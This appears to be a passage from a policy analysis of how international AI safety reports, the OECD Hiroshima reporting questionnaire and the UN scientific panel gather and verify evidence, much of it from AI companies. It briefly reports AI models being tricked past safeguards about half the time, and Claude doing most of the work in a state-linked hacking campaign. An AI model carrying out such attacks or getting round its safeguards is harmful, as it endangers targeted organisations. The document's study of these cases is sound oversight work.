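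Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for the report's narrower scope. They argue that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, because that is where governments must choose between acting too early and waiting too long. They point out that the Bletchley Declaration, signed by countries at the 2023 summit, emphasised safety risks at the frontier, although they acknowledge that it also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy. They also wanted to complement the UN panel, which has a broader remit.

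The last reason is the strongest. A single team can't cover everything well every year, and two international bodies gain little by summarising the same studies. Pouget and colleagues had recommended a similar split in 2024, between a broad UN-led process and a separate report on the risks of advanced AI. But the UN panel had not yet published anything when the writers dropped these subjects. Its preliminary report appeared five months later, on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), its seven areas include environmental implications and human rights, but none of the headings mentions copyright. Bengio co-chairs that panel, so he is well placed to make sure that at least one of the two reports covers each subject.

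Uncertainty is a weaker reason for leaving out these topics. Researchers know more about biased outputs than about loss of control, but they are still unsure how much harm bias causes across countries and uses. A good summary of a well-studied harm might also give a government more practical help than a careful account of how little researchers know about a future one.

Public criticism of the change seems to have been mild. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) noted that the new edition only briefly covered discrimination and social bias, which the 2025 edition had treated in more detail. It also contrasted the 2025 report's call for a "holistic and participatory approach" to bias with the 2026 report's emphasis on open-source models as a way for more of the world to participate. In 2024, before this cut, Pouget and colleagues had described the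 project as narrow in scope.

The report no longer has a section on market concentration, which is odd given Bengio's own views. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he worried that people pay too little attention to the use of AI to create monopolies or entrench political power. The report may still touch on this elsewhere.

Review became less useful for groups that work on the dropped subjects. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that studies bias in algorithms, joined the reviewers in the year that the section on bias disappeared, so the chapters it could comment on were mostly about other things. AI Forum New Zealand returned as a reviewer, but much of what it had asked for in 2025, such as attention to biased algorithms and data governance, now fell outside the report's main subject. Ireland's Seoighe had pressed the first edition's writers on human rights and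 had been pleased with the response, but the second edition left most of that subject to others.

The 2026 report no longer lists Shutterstock as a reviewer and no longer has a section on copyright. The two changes may be connected, since Shutterstock licenses millions of images and had a clearer stake in copyright than in topics such as biological weapons, but neither the company nor the report's team has said so.

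Bengio writes that he narrowed the scope "following extensive consultation", but does not name the people he consulted. It is unclear whether any group working on bias, privacy or the environment had a chance to object before the writing began. Developers might have welcomed the change, since they already faced lawsuits over copyright and complaints about energy use. But there is no evidence that they asked for it, and the remaining subjects, including cyberattacks and loss of control, are also unflattering to them.

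### The key updates and the next edition

Between the two editions, the team published two shorter reports called key updates. The UK government issued the first in October 2025, and Bengio explained in its foreword that AI was moving too quickly for one publication a year. That update covered new capabilities and their implications for biological risks, cybersecurity, jobs and human oversight. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

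The review of the two updates seems to have been much lighter. The advisory panel gave technical feedback on both, but neither lists a company or civil society organisation as a reviewer. The first lists five individuals who gave comments, and the second lists three. All eight are also among the 71 informal reviewers of the 2026 edition, so the team was relying on people it already knew. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it means fewer outsiders can catch mistakes.

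The second update especially needed such a check because much of it is about the companies' own conduct. It reports that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than twice as many as a year earlier. It also uses developers' figures to show that attackers given ten attempts could still trick a model into ignoring its safeguards about half the time. Leaving companies out of the review protected the *International AI Safety Report* team from pressure over wording, but the numbers still came from the companies. Outside testing specialists could have asked whether developers had measured success in the same way.

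The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025) lists four Australian contributors from civil society and industry that do not appear in the update's own acknowledgements: the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New, Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors Policy. The department lists the same four on its page about the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, whose own list does include them. It last edited both pages on 1 June 2026, so it may have copied the names from one to the other. If it did not, these organisations reviewed the second update without being acknowledged in it.

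The team does not seem to have announced a date, a scope or a review procedure for a third edition. The UK government has promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home for the report, and it has directed readers to the project's own website for future editions. In early 2025 it confirmed only that Bengio would stay on as chair for that year, and he later led the February 2026 edition.

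## Evidence that only AI companies hold

The *International AI Safety Report* cites what companies publish, so companies that decline to review it can still supply much of its evidence. In the 2026 edition's reference list, eleven of the first twelve entries are company documents about particular AI models, including Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's for GPT-5 and Google's for Gemini 3 Pro. Six of the eleven come from developers that did not review the draft, most of which are Chinese.

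International AI safety reports must rely on developers for some evidence because, before a model's release, usually only the developer and a few invited testers can use it. Only the developer can easily test it with its safeguards switched off. A system card published on release day is often the first evidence outsiders see, but the developer chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether such safety claims are accurate. It adds that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

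### What the asterisk marks

The 2026 edition marks "industry-affiliated references" with an asterisk. A note at the head of the reference list defines these as papers that a for-profit AI company published or that have more than half of their authors at one. This partly fills a gap in the report's six signs of a good source, none of which concerns who funded the work.

A count of the first 889 entries in the reference list gives an idea of how much of the evidence comes from companies. The list is in order of first citation, so these entries cover the chapters on capabilities and risks and the start of the one on risk management. Each entry counts once, however often the text cites it. The topics in the table are judgments based on the entries' titles.

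| Part of the reference list | Entries | With an asterisk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries 1–285, mostly on how AI works and what it can do | 285 | 92 | 32% |
| Entries 442–527, on cyberattacks | 86 | 28 | 33% |
| Entries 528–601, on biology and chemistry | 74 | 13 | 18% |
| Entries 754–803, on jobs | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| All of entries 1–889 | 889 | 178 | 20% |

The share is highest where companies have the best access to the evidence. Economists can study jobs using official statistics, but a developer knows most about what its own model can do and who has misused it. The overall 20% figure is a poor measure of influence, since one system card can support a headline finding while dozens of academic papers support the background.

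It is also too low, because the writers applied the asterisk unevenly. Google researchers wrote most of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but its entry has no asterisk. OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions and Google DeepMind's paper on the protein-folding system AlphaFold don't have one either. The DeepSeek-R1 paper appears twice, with an asterisk as a preprint and without one as an article in *Nature*. Many of the unmarked company papers came out in journals or at conferences, so the writers may have checked preprints and company reports more carefully, although peer-reviewed papers can come from companies too. At least ten of the unmarked entries among the first 285 look like company papers, and counting them would raise the company share of those 285 from 32% to about 36%.

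The definition leaves other gaps because it ignores who funded a study and who supplied the data. A study of emotional well-being among ChatGPT users lists eleven authors, four from OpenAI and seven from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It correctly has no asterisk under the rule, although the research depended on OpenAI's co-operation. Publications by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have no asterisk either.

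Some sources marked with an asterisk are unflattering to the industry, such as the study by Singh and colleagues of how big developers gained an advantage on Chatbot Arena. The asterisk also marks threat reports by security firms such as CrowdStrike, which few readers would call AI companies. It is still useful, but a sentence naming the company and what it measured would tell readers more.

### Tests for help with biological weapons

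The 2026 edition lists as a key development that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Its sources on biology include an Anthropic document on activating stronger protections, an OpenAI article on preparing for future capabilities, and Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

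Developers ask models questions about laboratory work and compare the answers with those of experts. They also run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, describes an uplift study in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model, without its usual safeguards, scored 63%. The groups were small, with at most about ten people in each. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its danger threshold, and it switched on stronger safeguards as a precaution.

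The 2026 edition cites research on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire in a laboratory and can't easily write down. A novice who lacks it might fail to make a weapon even with an excellent plan. On the other hand, a short study with a few participants could miss help that a determined group would get over several months.

Outsiders could confirm that Anthropic had announced new safeguards, and they could try to bypass them. They could also run their own tests on released models, and the report cites one such test of virology knowledge. But they couldn't repeat the uplift study, because they had neither the unprotected model nor the full marking scheme. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed about chemical and biological testing of o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies'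 reports were among the most detailed available, but all three had gaps, for instance in their examples of test material, some of which would be dangerous to publish.

The report's careful phrase "could not rule out" describes the limits of the tests, and the sentence makes clear that the companies themselves chose to add safeguards. A minister reading quickly might still take it to mean that the models help novices, which the tests did not establish.

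A report that names only the developers whose models tested as potentially dangerous can mislead readers about the companies it leaves out. Suppose two developers have equally capable models. One hires biologists who know how to get the best out of the model, and it scores well enough to cause alarm. The other asks a few simple questions, gets poor answers and decides there is no cause for concern. The report would name only the first developer as having a model that might be dangerous, although that developer did the better testing. The report would be more informative if it also said which developers had run no serious test.

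### Company reports of cyberattacks

The 2026 edition also finds that "more evidence has emerged" of AI in real cyberattacks. It attributes this finding to AI companies' security analyses, which "indicate" that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI tools. Here the report names the kind of source in the sentence itself, so a reader doesn't have to look for an asterisk.

These analyses resemble case reports more than experiments. A company notices suspicious activity on its service, examines the account's conversations, closes the account and later publishes a description. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations. The company estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and said that only a few of the attempts succeeded.

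Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat that estimate, because Anthropic had the conversations and did not name the victims. Other security teams can sometimes check a case through traces that an attacker leaves, such as malicious code or internet addresses, but the report on the Claude attacks included few such traces. Governments may have seen more evidence. The 2026 edition can also draw on public assessments of the wider threat by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the US intelligence community, though officials may rely partly on the same companies for information.

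Like any case reports, these can't be used to calculate how often misuse happens. Companies see only the misuse they catch on their own services. They can't watch someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose files anybody can obtain, and runs it on a private computer. "More evidence" might mean more attacks, better detection or more publishing. The 2026 edition's list includes four OpenAI reports on misuse dated between October 2024 and October 2025. If a company starts publishing such reports regularly, the number of known cases will rise even if attacks do not.

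AI developers have reasons both to play down misuse of their models and to publicize it. An account of misuse is embarrassing, but it also advertises how capable the model is and how alert the security team is. Firms that sell protection against attacks have a simpler reason to make the threat look large.

The cautious verb "indicate" suited this evidence, and later events have borne out the concern. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists AI models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws among the once-hypothetical risks that are now documented.

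### Emotional attachment to ChatGPT

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and about 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The 2026 edition cites OpenAI's page, with an asterisk, in its section on human autonomy. If the 0.15% share held for all 700 million people who use leading AI systems each week, according to the report, about a million people would show these signs.

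OpenAI defined the signs of attachment and then estimated how often conversations matched its definition. It did not interview a random sample of users or have doctors examine them. On the same page, it announced that an updated model handled such conversations better, so the estimate served partly as context for a product announcement.

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change figures for rare events. In a hypothetical example, 500 out of a million users are heavily attached to a chatbot. An automated check identifies all 500 but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, or about 1,000 people. The company then counts about 1,500 users, or 0.15%, which is three times the true figure of 0.05% even though the check was right about 99.9% of users. A check could also undercount, since one that looks for certain phrases may miss people who express attachment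 differently.

To test the estimate, an outsider would need the definition, a sample of conversations and OpenAI's decision on each. Privacy is a good reason not to publish the conversations, but it is a weaker objection to letting a few independent clinicians label a sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish how often they agreed with the company.

The report gives this evidence less prominence than the findings on weapons and cyberattacks, and leaves it out of the key developments. It cites the company's figure alongside mostly academic studies of chatbot use, loneliness and dependence. This placement is reasonable because surveys and trials can show whether attachment harms people, although their participants may be unusual, and the figure gives a rough idea of how many people might be affected.

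### OpenAI's o3 results

The writers finished the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced early results for o3, a model it had not yet released, and Bengio made an exception to the usual process by adding a note and a chart about them at the front. He wrote that o3 was much stronger than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, and that it beat many human experts on some of them.

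One of the four tests in the chart was Epoch AI's FrontierMath. Mathematicians wrote new problems for it, and Epoch kept most of them private so that developers could not train models on the answers. Earlier models had solved about 2% of the problems, and OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25%.

OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch first disclosed this in a revised version of its paper, on the day OpenAI announced the o3 results. In January 2025 its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians writing the problems about it. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to all of these problems and their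 solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch was holding back for its own checks. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

All of this was public before the safety report came out at the end of January, but Bengio's note does not mention it. Besiroglu and his Epoch colleague Anson Ho were both in the report's writing group. The report lists their employer but does not disclose that Epoch had a contract with the company whose result appeared in the chart. Nothing suggests that either of them wrote the note.

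None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. A company needs hard problems to measure progress, and somebody has to pay mathematicians to write them. But Bengio could have said in a sentence that OpenAI had run the test itself, on an unreleased model, using problems it owned.

Epoch tested o3 after its public release in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. This doesn't quite refute OpenAI's December score, because the released model differed from the version OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably let its version use more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. Epoch's result showed what customers could expect from the product, but Epoch would have needed the earlier version to check OpenAI's score.

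Bengio took the results as a sign that AI might keep advancing quickly or even speed up. That broader conclusion has held up well, as FrontierMath scores did keep rising. He also pointed out that there was no public information about o3's real-world performance. But the procedure was weak, because a company's announcement reached the front of a government-backed report within weeks, while everyone else's evidence had to be public by 5 December.

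### Outside evaluators

One remedy is for an organisation other than the developer to run the tests. METR, a non-profit, measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Its measurements seem to be the source of the 2026 edition's statement that agents can reliably do some half-hour programming tasks, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR gives the same kind of task to models from different companies, so its results are much easier to compare than figures from separate system cards.

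Developers say they welcome third-party evaluations. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes them as additional evidence for claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI adds that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and only asked them questions. Testing an agent that can use tools and work for hours takes more time and money, and more help from the developer.

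Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their results less rigorous. When evaluators find that a model is safe, they may simply have run out of time to find a problem. Researchers whom companies haven't invited are in a worse position, because the companies' terms of service can forbid their work. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* contrasts them with people who look for flaws in ordinary software, who have some legal protection and established rules for reporting what they find.

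Outside researchers have nevertheless published a large body of work. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation groups had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, including 211 test results pointing to a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer. The researchers judged that 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk and then looked for the company's response to each.

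Casper and colleagues found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public for 154 of the 179, or 86%. To count, the company had to describe a change, such as a new safeguard, and credit the outside finding for it. A developer that fixed a fault without announcing it, or without crediting the finding, would count as not having responded. The study therefore shows that the public usually can't tell whether a company responded, not that companies ignored 86% of the problems. It also found that 40 of the 211 findings had some effect on policy, but only one case involved binding action.

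This makes outside findings awkward for an assessment body to use. If an evaluator finds a fault in March and the report comes out the following February, the writers may not know whether the fault still exists. They could ask the developer, but that would mean relying on its word again. Casper, who helped write both full editions of the safety report, and the other researchers recommend formal arrangements for access, response and follow-up, like those for food, medicines and transport.

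Academic safety research also gets little independent checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Although the sample is tiny and only one person coded it, the top of Navaie's margin of error for the share of papers citing such checks is 28%, so citing them is unlikely to be common.

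### Government testing

Governments can test models themselves, and in some areas they have expertise that private evaluators lack. Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the main example. The institute says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world since November 2023. Developers may be more willing to show a sensitive model to a state body than to a charity or a university.

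The institute's main purpose, however, is to inform governments. When it published results for five models in May 2024, it identified them only by colours. The results supported the general statement that leading models could answer expert questions in chemistry and biology. But readers could not tell which company's model had done best or worst, so they could not use the results to check a particular system card.

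Under voluntary arrangements, a developer can refuse the next test, so a government tester may also hesitate to criticise it. Government testing helps most when the tester can choose the model and the date and can publish unwelcome results.

The 2026 edition cites at least eight publications by the institute, none with an asterisk, since the mark is only for companies. Institute staff who worked in the report's secretariat may know of unpublished results, but the writers can't cite these, and readers can't check an unpublished test, whether a government or a company ran it.

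### Disclosure laws

A law can apply to developers that would ignore a voluntary questionnaire. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Singer and colleagues describe its approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies have powers to check their claims. The authors hope this will produce evidence for later policy. Several of them have since changed jobs, and they disclose that one now works for Anthropic and another for the California office that handles incident reports.

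*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) explains that the law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about such risks may be the most valuable part for anyone who uses system cards as evidence. A developer that exaggerates its test results may now have to pay a penalty as well as risk its reputation, which was the main risk before the law.

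The law doesn't make companies' internal files public. Companies can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is due to publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. As of late 2026, the public has mainly gained access to documents that the companies write about themselves.

These frameworks have become more detailed. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated theirs as American and European deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it has a reason to mark companies down, but anyone can check the frameworks for numerical thresholds.

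New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it has added no incident reports yet because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has gone further and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

The European Union's rules give its regulator much more access to evidence than they give the public. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice send detailed safety reports on their most advanced models to the Commission's AI Office, but publish only summaries, and only where needed. The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues criticise it for not specifying what that means in practice. An international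 panel would still have to ask for a full safety report, and neither the Commission nor the developer is obliged to provide it.

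## The OECD questionnaire for AI developers

The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large rich democracies, uses a questionnaire to learn how companies manage the risks of AI. Every participating developer gets the same questions, whereas Bengio's 2024 call for evidence let companies and charities decide what to send. Developers have been able to fill in the questionnaire since February 2025, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, publishes their answers in full.

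The questionnaire grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started at its 2023 summit in Japan. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as identifying risks and reporting on them publicly. In March 2024 the G7 committed to monitoring how companies applied the code, and the OECD designed the questionnaire for that purpose. Twenty organisations in ten countries piloted it, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Academics, civil society and business all helped draft the questions. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) notes that "leading AI developers" informed the design, so some companies helped write the questions they later answered.

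### One question, two answers

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven areas: identifying risks, managing risks and security, transparency about AI systems, governance and incidents, labelling of AI-made content, safety research, and benefits to society. Nearly all allow free-text answers of any length. The OECD estimated in *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* that the form takes three to four hours. It told companies to leave out confidential data, so the questionnaire could not collect the unpublished test results that assessment bodies most lack.

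The first question is how the organisation defines or classifies types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". OpenAI and Anthropic published their answers on 15 April 2025.

In OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the answer on how the company classifies risks is about 300 words long. OpenAI says it rates its models' capabilities in several risk categories. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before further development. The company also sorts risks by likelihood and impact into acceptable, needing mitigation and unacceptable, and it lists eight areas it watches, from help with biological attacks to bias. The answer does not explain what a model would have to be able to do to be rated "High", or give the rating of any actual model.

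Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question with one sentence directing readers to a section of the Transparency Hub, the company's website on safety practices. Of Anthropic's 39 answers, 36 send readers there. The hub may well be more detailed than OpenAI's 300 words, so Anthropic doesn't necessarily disclose less, but it can edit the hub at any time. The page it cited in April 2025, *Voluntary Commitments*, has since changed and now describes how the company complies with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Readers who want Anthropic's 2025 answer have to find an archived copy.

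Another question was whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, and both companies answered yes. A company that reads one report a year could truthfully give the same answer as one with a full-time team working on them.

OpenAI was more specific about testing. It said it worked with more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, before releasing its GPT-4o model. Someone could check that claim by contacting the testers. However, these figures measure only effort, and OpenAI did not report what the testers found or how much of it the company fixed.

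### Who took part

The OECD published 25 reports in the first round, between February and December 2025. Japanese organisations submitted nine and American ones seven. Organisations from Canada and Germany submitted two each, and those from Denmark, India, Israel, Romania and South Korea one each. The participants included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as telecoms firms, consultancies and a South Korean school.

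*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for two American think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, covers the first 24 reports. Eighteen came from organisations with at least 250 employees and three from firms with fewer than ten. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and their length had little to do with the developer's importance. The appendix lists Microsoft's report at 60 pages, Anthropic's at 10 and the school's at 14.

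Meta, xAI, Mistral and Cohere did not take part, and neither did any Chinese developer. Chinese companies seem to have been ineligible, because participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or to a related AI partnership, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. The same rule may exclude companies from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. Meta and xAI are American and were therefore eligible, so they presumably chose not to take part. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the questionnaire submitted a report.

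### What the OECD concluded

In September 2025, the OECD published its analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, which covers 20 organisations. In its introduction to the scheme, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD now says the analysis covered all 25 reports, but the last five, including Amazon's, came out after September.

The analysis found that larger technology firms pay more attention to society-wide risks and have more advanced ways of testing for them. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations tell users when they are dealing with AI, but few have adopted technical labels such as watermarks. The OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, adds that companies often work with academics and governments but less with civil society. Several participants also found that filling in the form had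 improved communication between their technical, legal and executive staff.

These are useful findings about what companies report. The OECD (2025) went further at the start of its press release, saying that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The answers show only that developers say they are taking such steps.

Suppose two companies both answer that they try to break every model before release. Each finds 40 flaws, but the first company fixes all 40 and the second fixes 10. Both answers are true, and they could be identical. To tell the companies apart, a reader would need the number of flaws each found and fixed, and some evidence that the fixes worked.

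Bogen and colleagues found that in the real reports, companies described their safety tests but seldom gave error rates or scores. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. The study discloses conflicts of interest. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one author has since joined Amazon's cloud business. But its criticism that the reports are vague and hard to verify is unflattering to those three companies, all of which submitted one.

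An assessment body could still cite OpenAI's answer as evidence that OpenAI has a rule about models rated "High". To conclude that OpenAI follows the rule, the body would need other sources for the ratings, release dates and safeguards of particular models. A published rule makes that check possible because outsiders know what to look for.

### Whether anyone checks the answers

Under the rules in *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers or check whether they are true.

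Companies must attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD may ask for supporting information, which it doesn't publish, and may remove a company from its list of participants if an answer is inaccurate or the company's conduct doesn't match its answers. But the rules don't assign anyone to look for such cases. A journalist or a former employee might expose one. The company would then lose its listing and some of its reputation, whereas a false statement about catastrophic risk can lead to a fine under California's law.

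Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies state which parts of their reports an independent auditor has examined, when, and with what result. This would require little of the OECD, and companies that had paid for an audit would have a reason to support it.

### Version 2.0

The OECD (2026) launched a new version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It wanted to make the form easier for small and medium-sized firms to use. According to its press release (2026), it also wanted to reach beyond large model developers to the many companies that build on or use their models. First-round participants had asked for clearer guidance and more structured answers. Hersey (2025) attributed some of the wide variation between first-round reports to the unstructured form in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*.

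The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* combines checkboxes with text fields. Respondents say whether they develop models, build applications or deploy AI systems, and labels show which of these groups each question is for. New questions cover AI agents, which can plan and act with some independence.

The question that OpenAI and Anthropic answered so differently now has two parts. In the first, companies tick the methods they use to classify risks, such as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities or following outside guidance. The *International AI Safety Report* is one of the examples given of such guidance. In the second, companies must describe in their own words how they decide when a severe risk becomes "unreasonable", and they may give examples of situations in which their own systems could pose such a risk. The new question is better because a company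 with no threshold will find it harder to hide that in a long answer about categories.

Other parts of the form make it easier to give an impressive answer. One question lists 17 ways of finding risks, including "independent third-party red teaming", in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses. A company that hired outsiders for two days last year can tick the same box as one that brings them in for months before every release. Companies that publish summaries of test results tick a box and add a link, so the form itself may not include the results.

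By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 35 reports in the second round.

| Country | First round (2025) | Second round (October–November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Others | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Almost all of the growth came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and probably recruited French organisations. The French newcomers include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, so the OECD reached beyond model developers. Cohere of Canada also joined. Nine of the 25 first-round participants did not return, among them Amazon and SoftBank. The rules allow the OECD to delist an organisation that goes more than a year without reporting, but the OECD may be giving companies time to switch to the new form.

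### The case for fixed questions

In an open call, a company's silence on a subject is hard to interpret. A developer that sends nothing about spying by its own staff may have no protection against it, or may not have thought the subject relevant. In its first form, the OECD asked every company whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, so readers can see which companies avoided the question. Version 2.0 goes further by including a "Not currently implemented" box in its question on how companies control AI agents.

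Fixed questions also restrict selective submission by preventing companies from choosing their subjects, but companies can still choose their examples. A developer that had run ten tests could answer every question truthfully while describing only the four tests with the best results. Neither version includes a question about how many tests a company ran on its latest model and how many it published. That would be the most valuable question to add for anyone writing an evidence synthesis.

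Some companies are also uneasy about being compared. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants and described the results in an OECD blog post, also called *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. When they presented a draft system for scoring the reports at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants strongly objected that rankings would distort incentives and discourage companies from taking part. The objection has some merit, even though companies with weak practices have their own reasons to dislike rankings. While nobody checks the answers, a company that admitted a gap would score below one that hid it. This supports verifying the answers before scoring them, but it is a weak reason to avoid comparison altogether, since the G7 wanted the reports to be comparable.

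Another problem with tick-boxes is that a list of good practices shows companies what a good answer looks like. Under the first version, a firm with no real process had to invent one in its own words, which is harder than ticking a box. Version 2.0 still has enough compulsory text questions to keep some of this difficulty. If companies start copying each other's wording in those answers, the reports will become easier to compare but less informative.

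The burden on small firms seems manageable, since three firms with fewer than ten employees completed the first version. For many, the harder problem was that some questions didn't apply to them. A firm that builds a product on another company's model often can't know how that company collected its training data, and the new role labels should let it skip some of those questions. Version 2.0 isn't obviously shorter. Its first two areas have 14 questions instead of 16, but those 14 have about 20 follow-up questions, some with long lists of options. Ticking boxes is still quicker than writing, and an optional question about staff time and costs may eventually show how heavy the burden is.

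Better wording can't solve self-selection. When the OECD launched version 2.0, it named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it, but only about 20 of them had a published report by the end of November 2026. Mistral and Amazon were among those without one. Meta and xAI had neither made the pledge nor published a report in either round.

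## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The United Nations panel covers far more topics than the *International AI Safety Report*, including farming and children's rights. It also has a stronger mandate, because the General Assembly created it by consensus. But it has no questionnaire like the OECD's, and under its rules, companies and charities have no formal way to send it evidence.

### Rules and members

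The UN General Assembly set up the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They summarise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. They must produce one report a year for governments, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and they can add shorter thematic briefs.

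More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel during an open call in September and October 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, the Inquirer reported. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. On 3 March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

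The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* states that panel members are unpaid. A large company or university can afford to lend the panel an expert for three years, but a small charity might struggle to.

Candidates had to disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and those appointed must keep their disclosures up to date. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. It also does not set out what should happen when a member has a conflict of interest, for example whether someone who works for Google may draft a passage about Google's models.

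The panel can form working groups and "consult informally with external experts". Informal consultation lets a member call a specialist the same day, but nobody has to record whom the panel consulted, what those experts sent or what interests they had.

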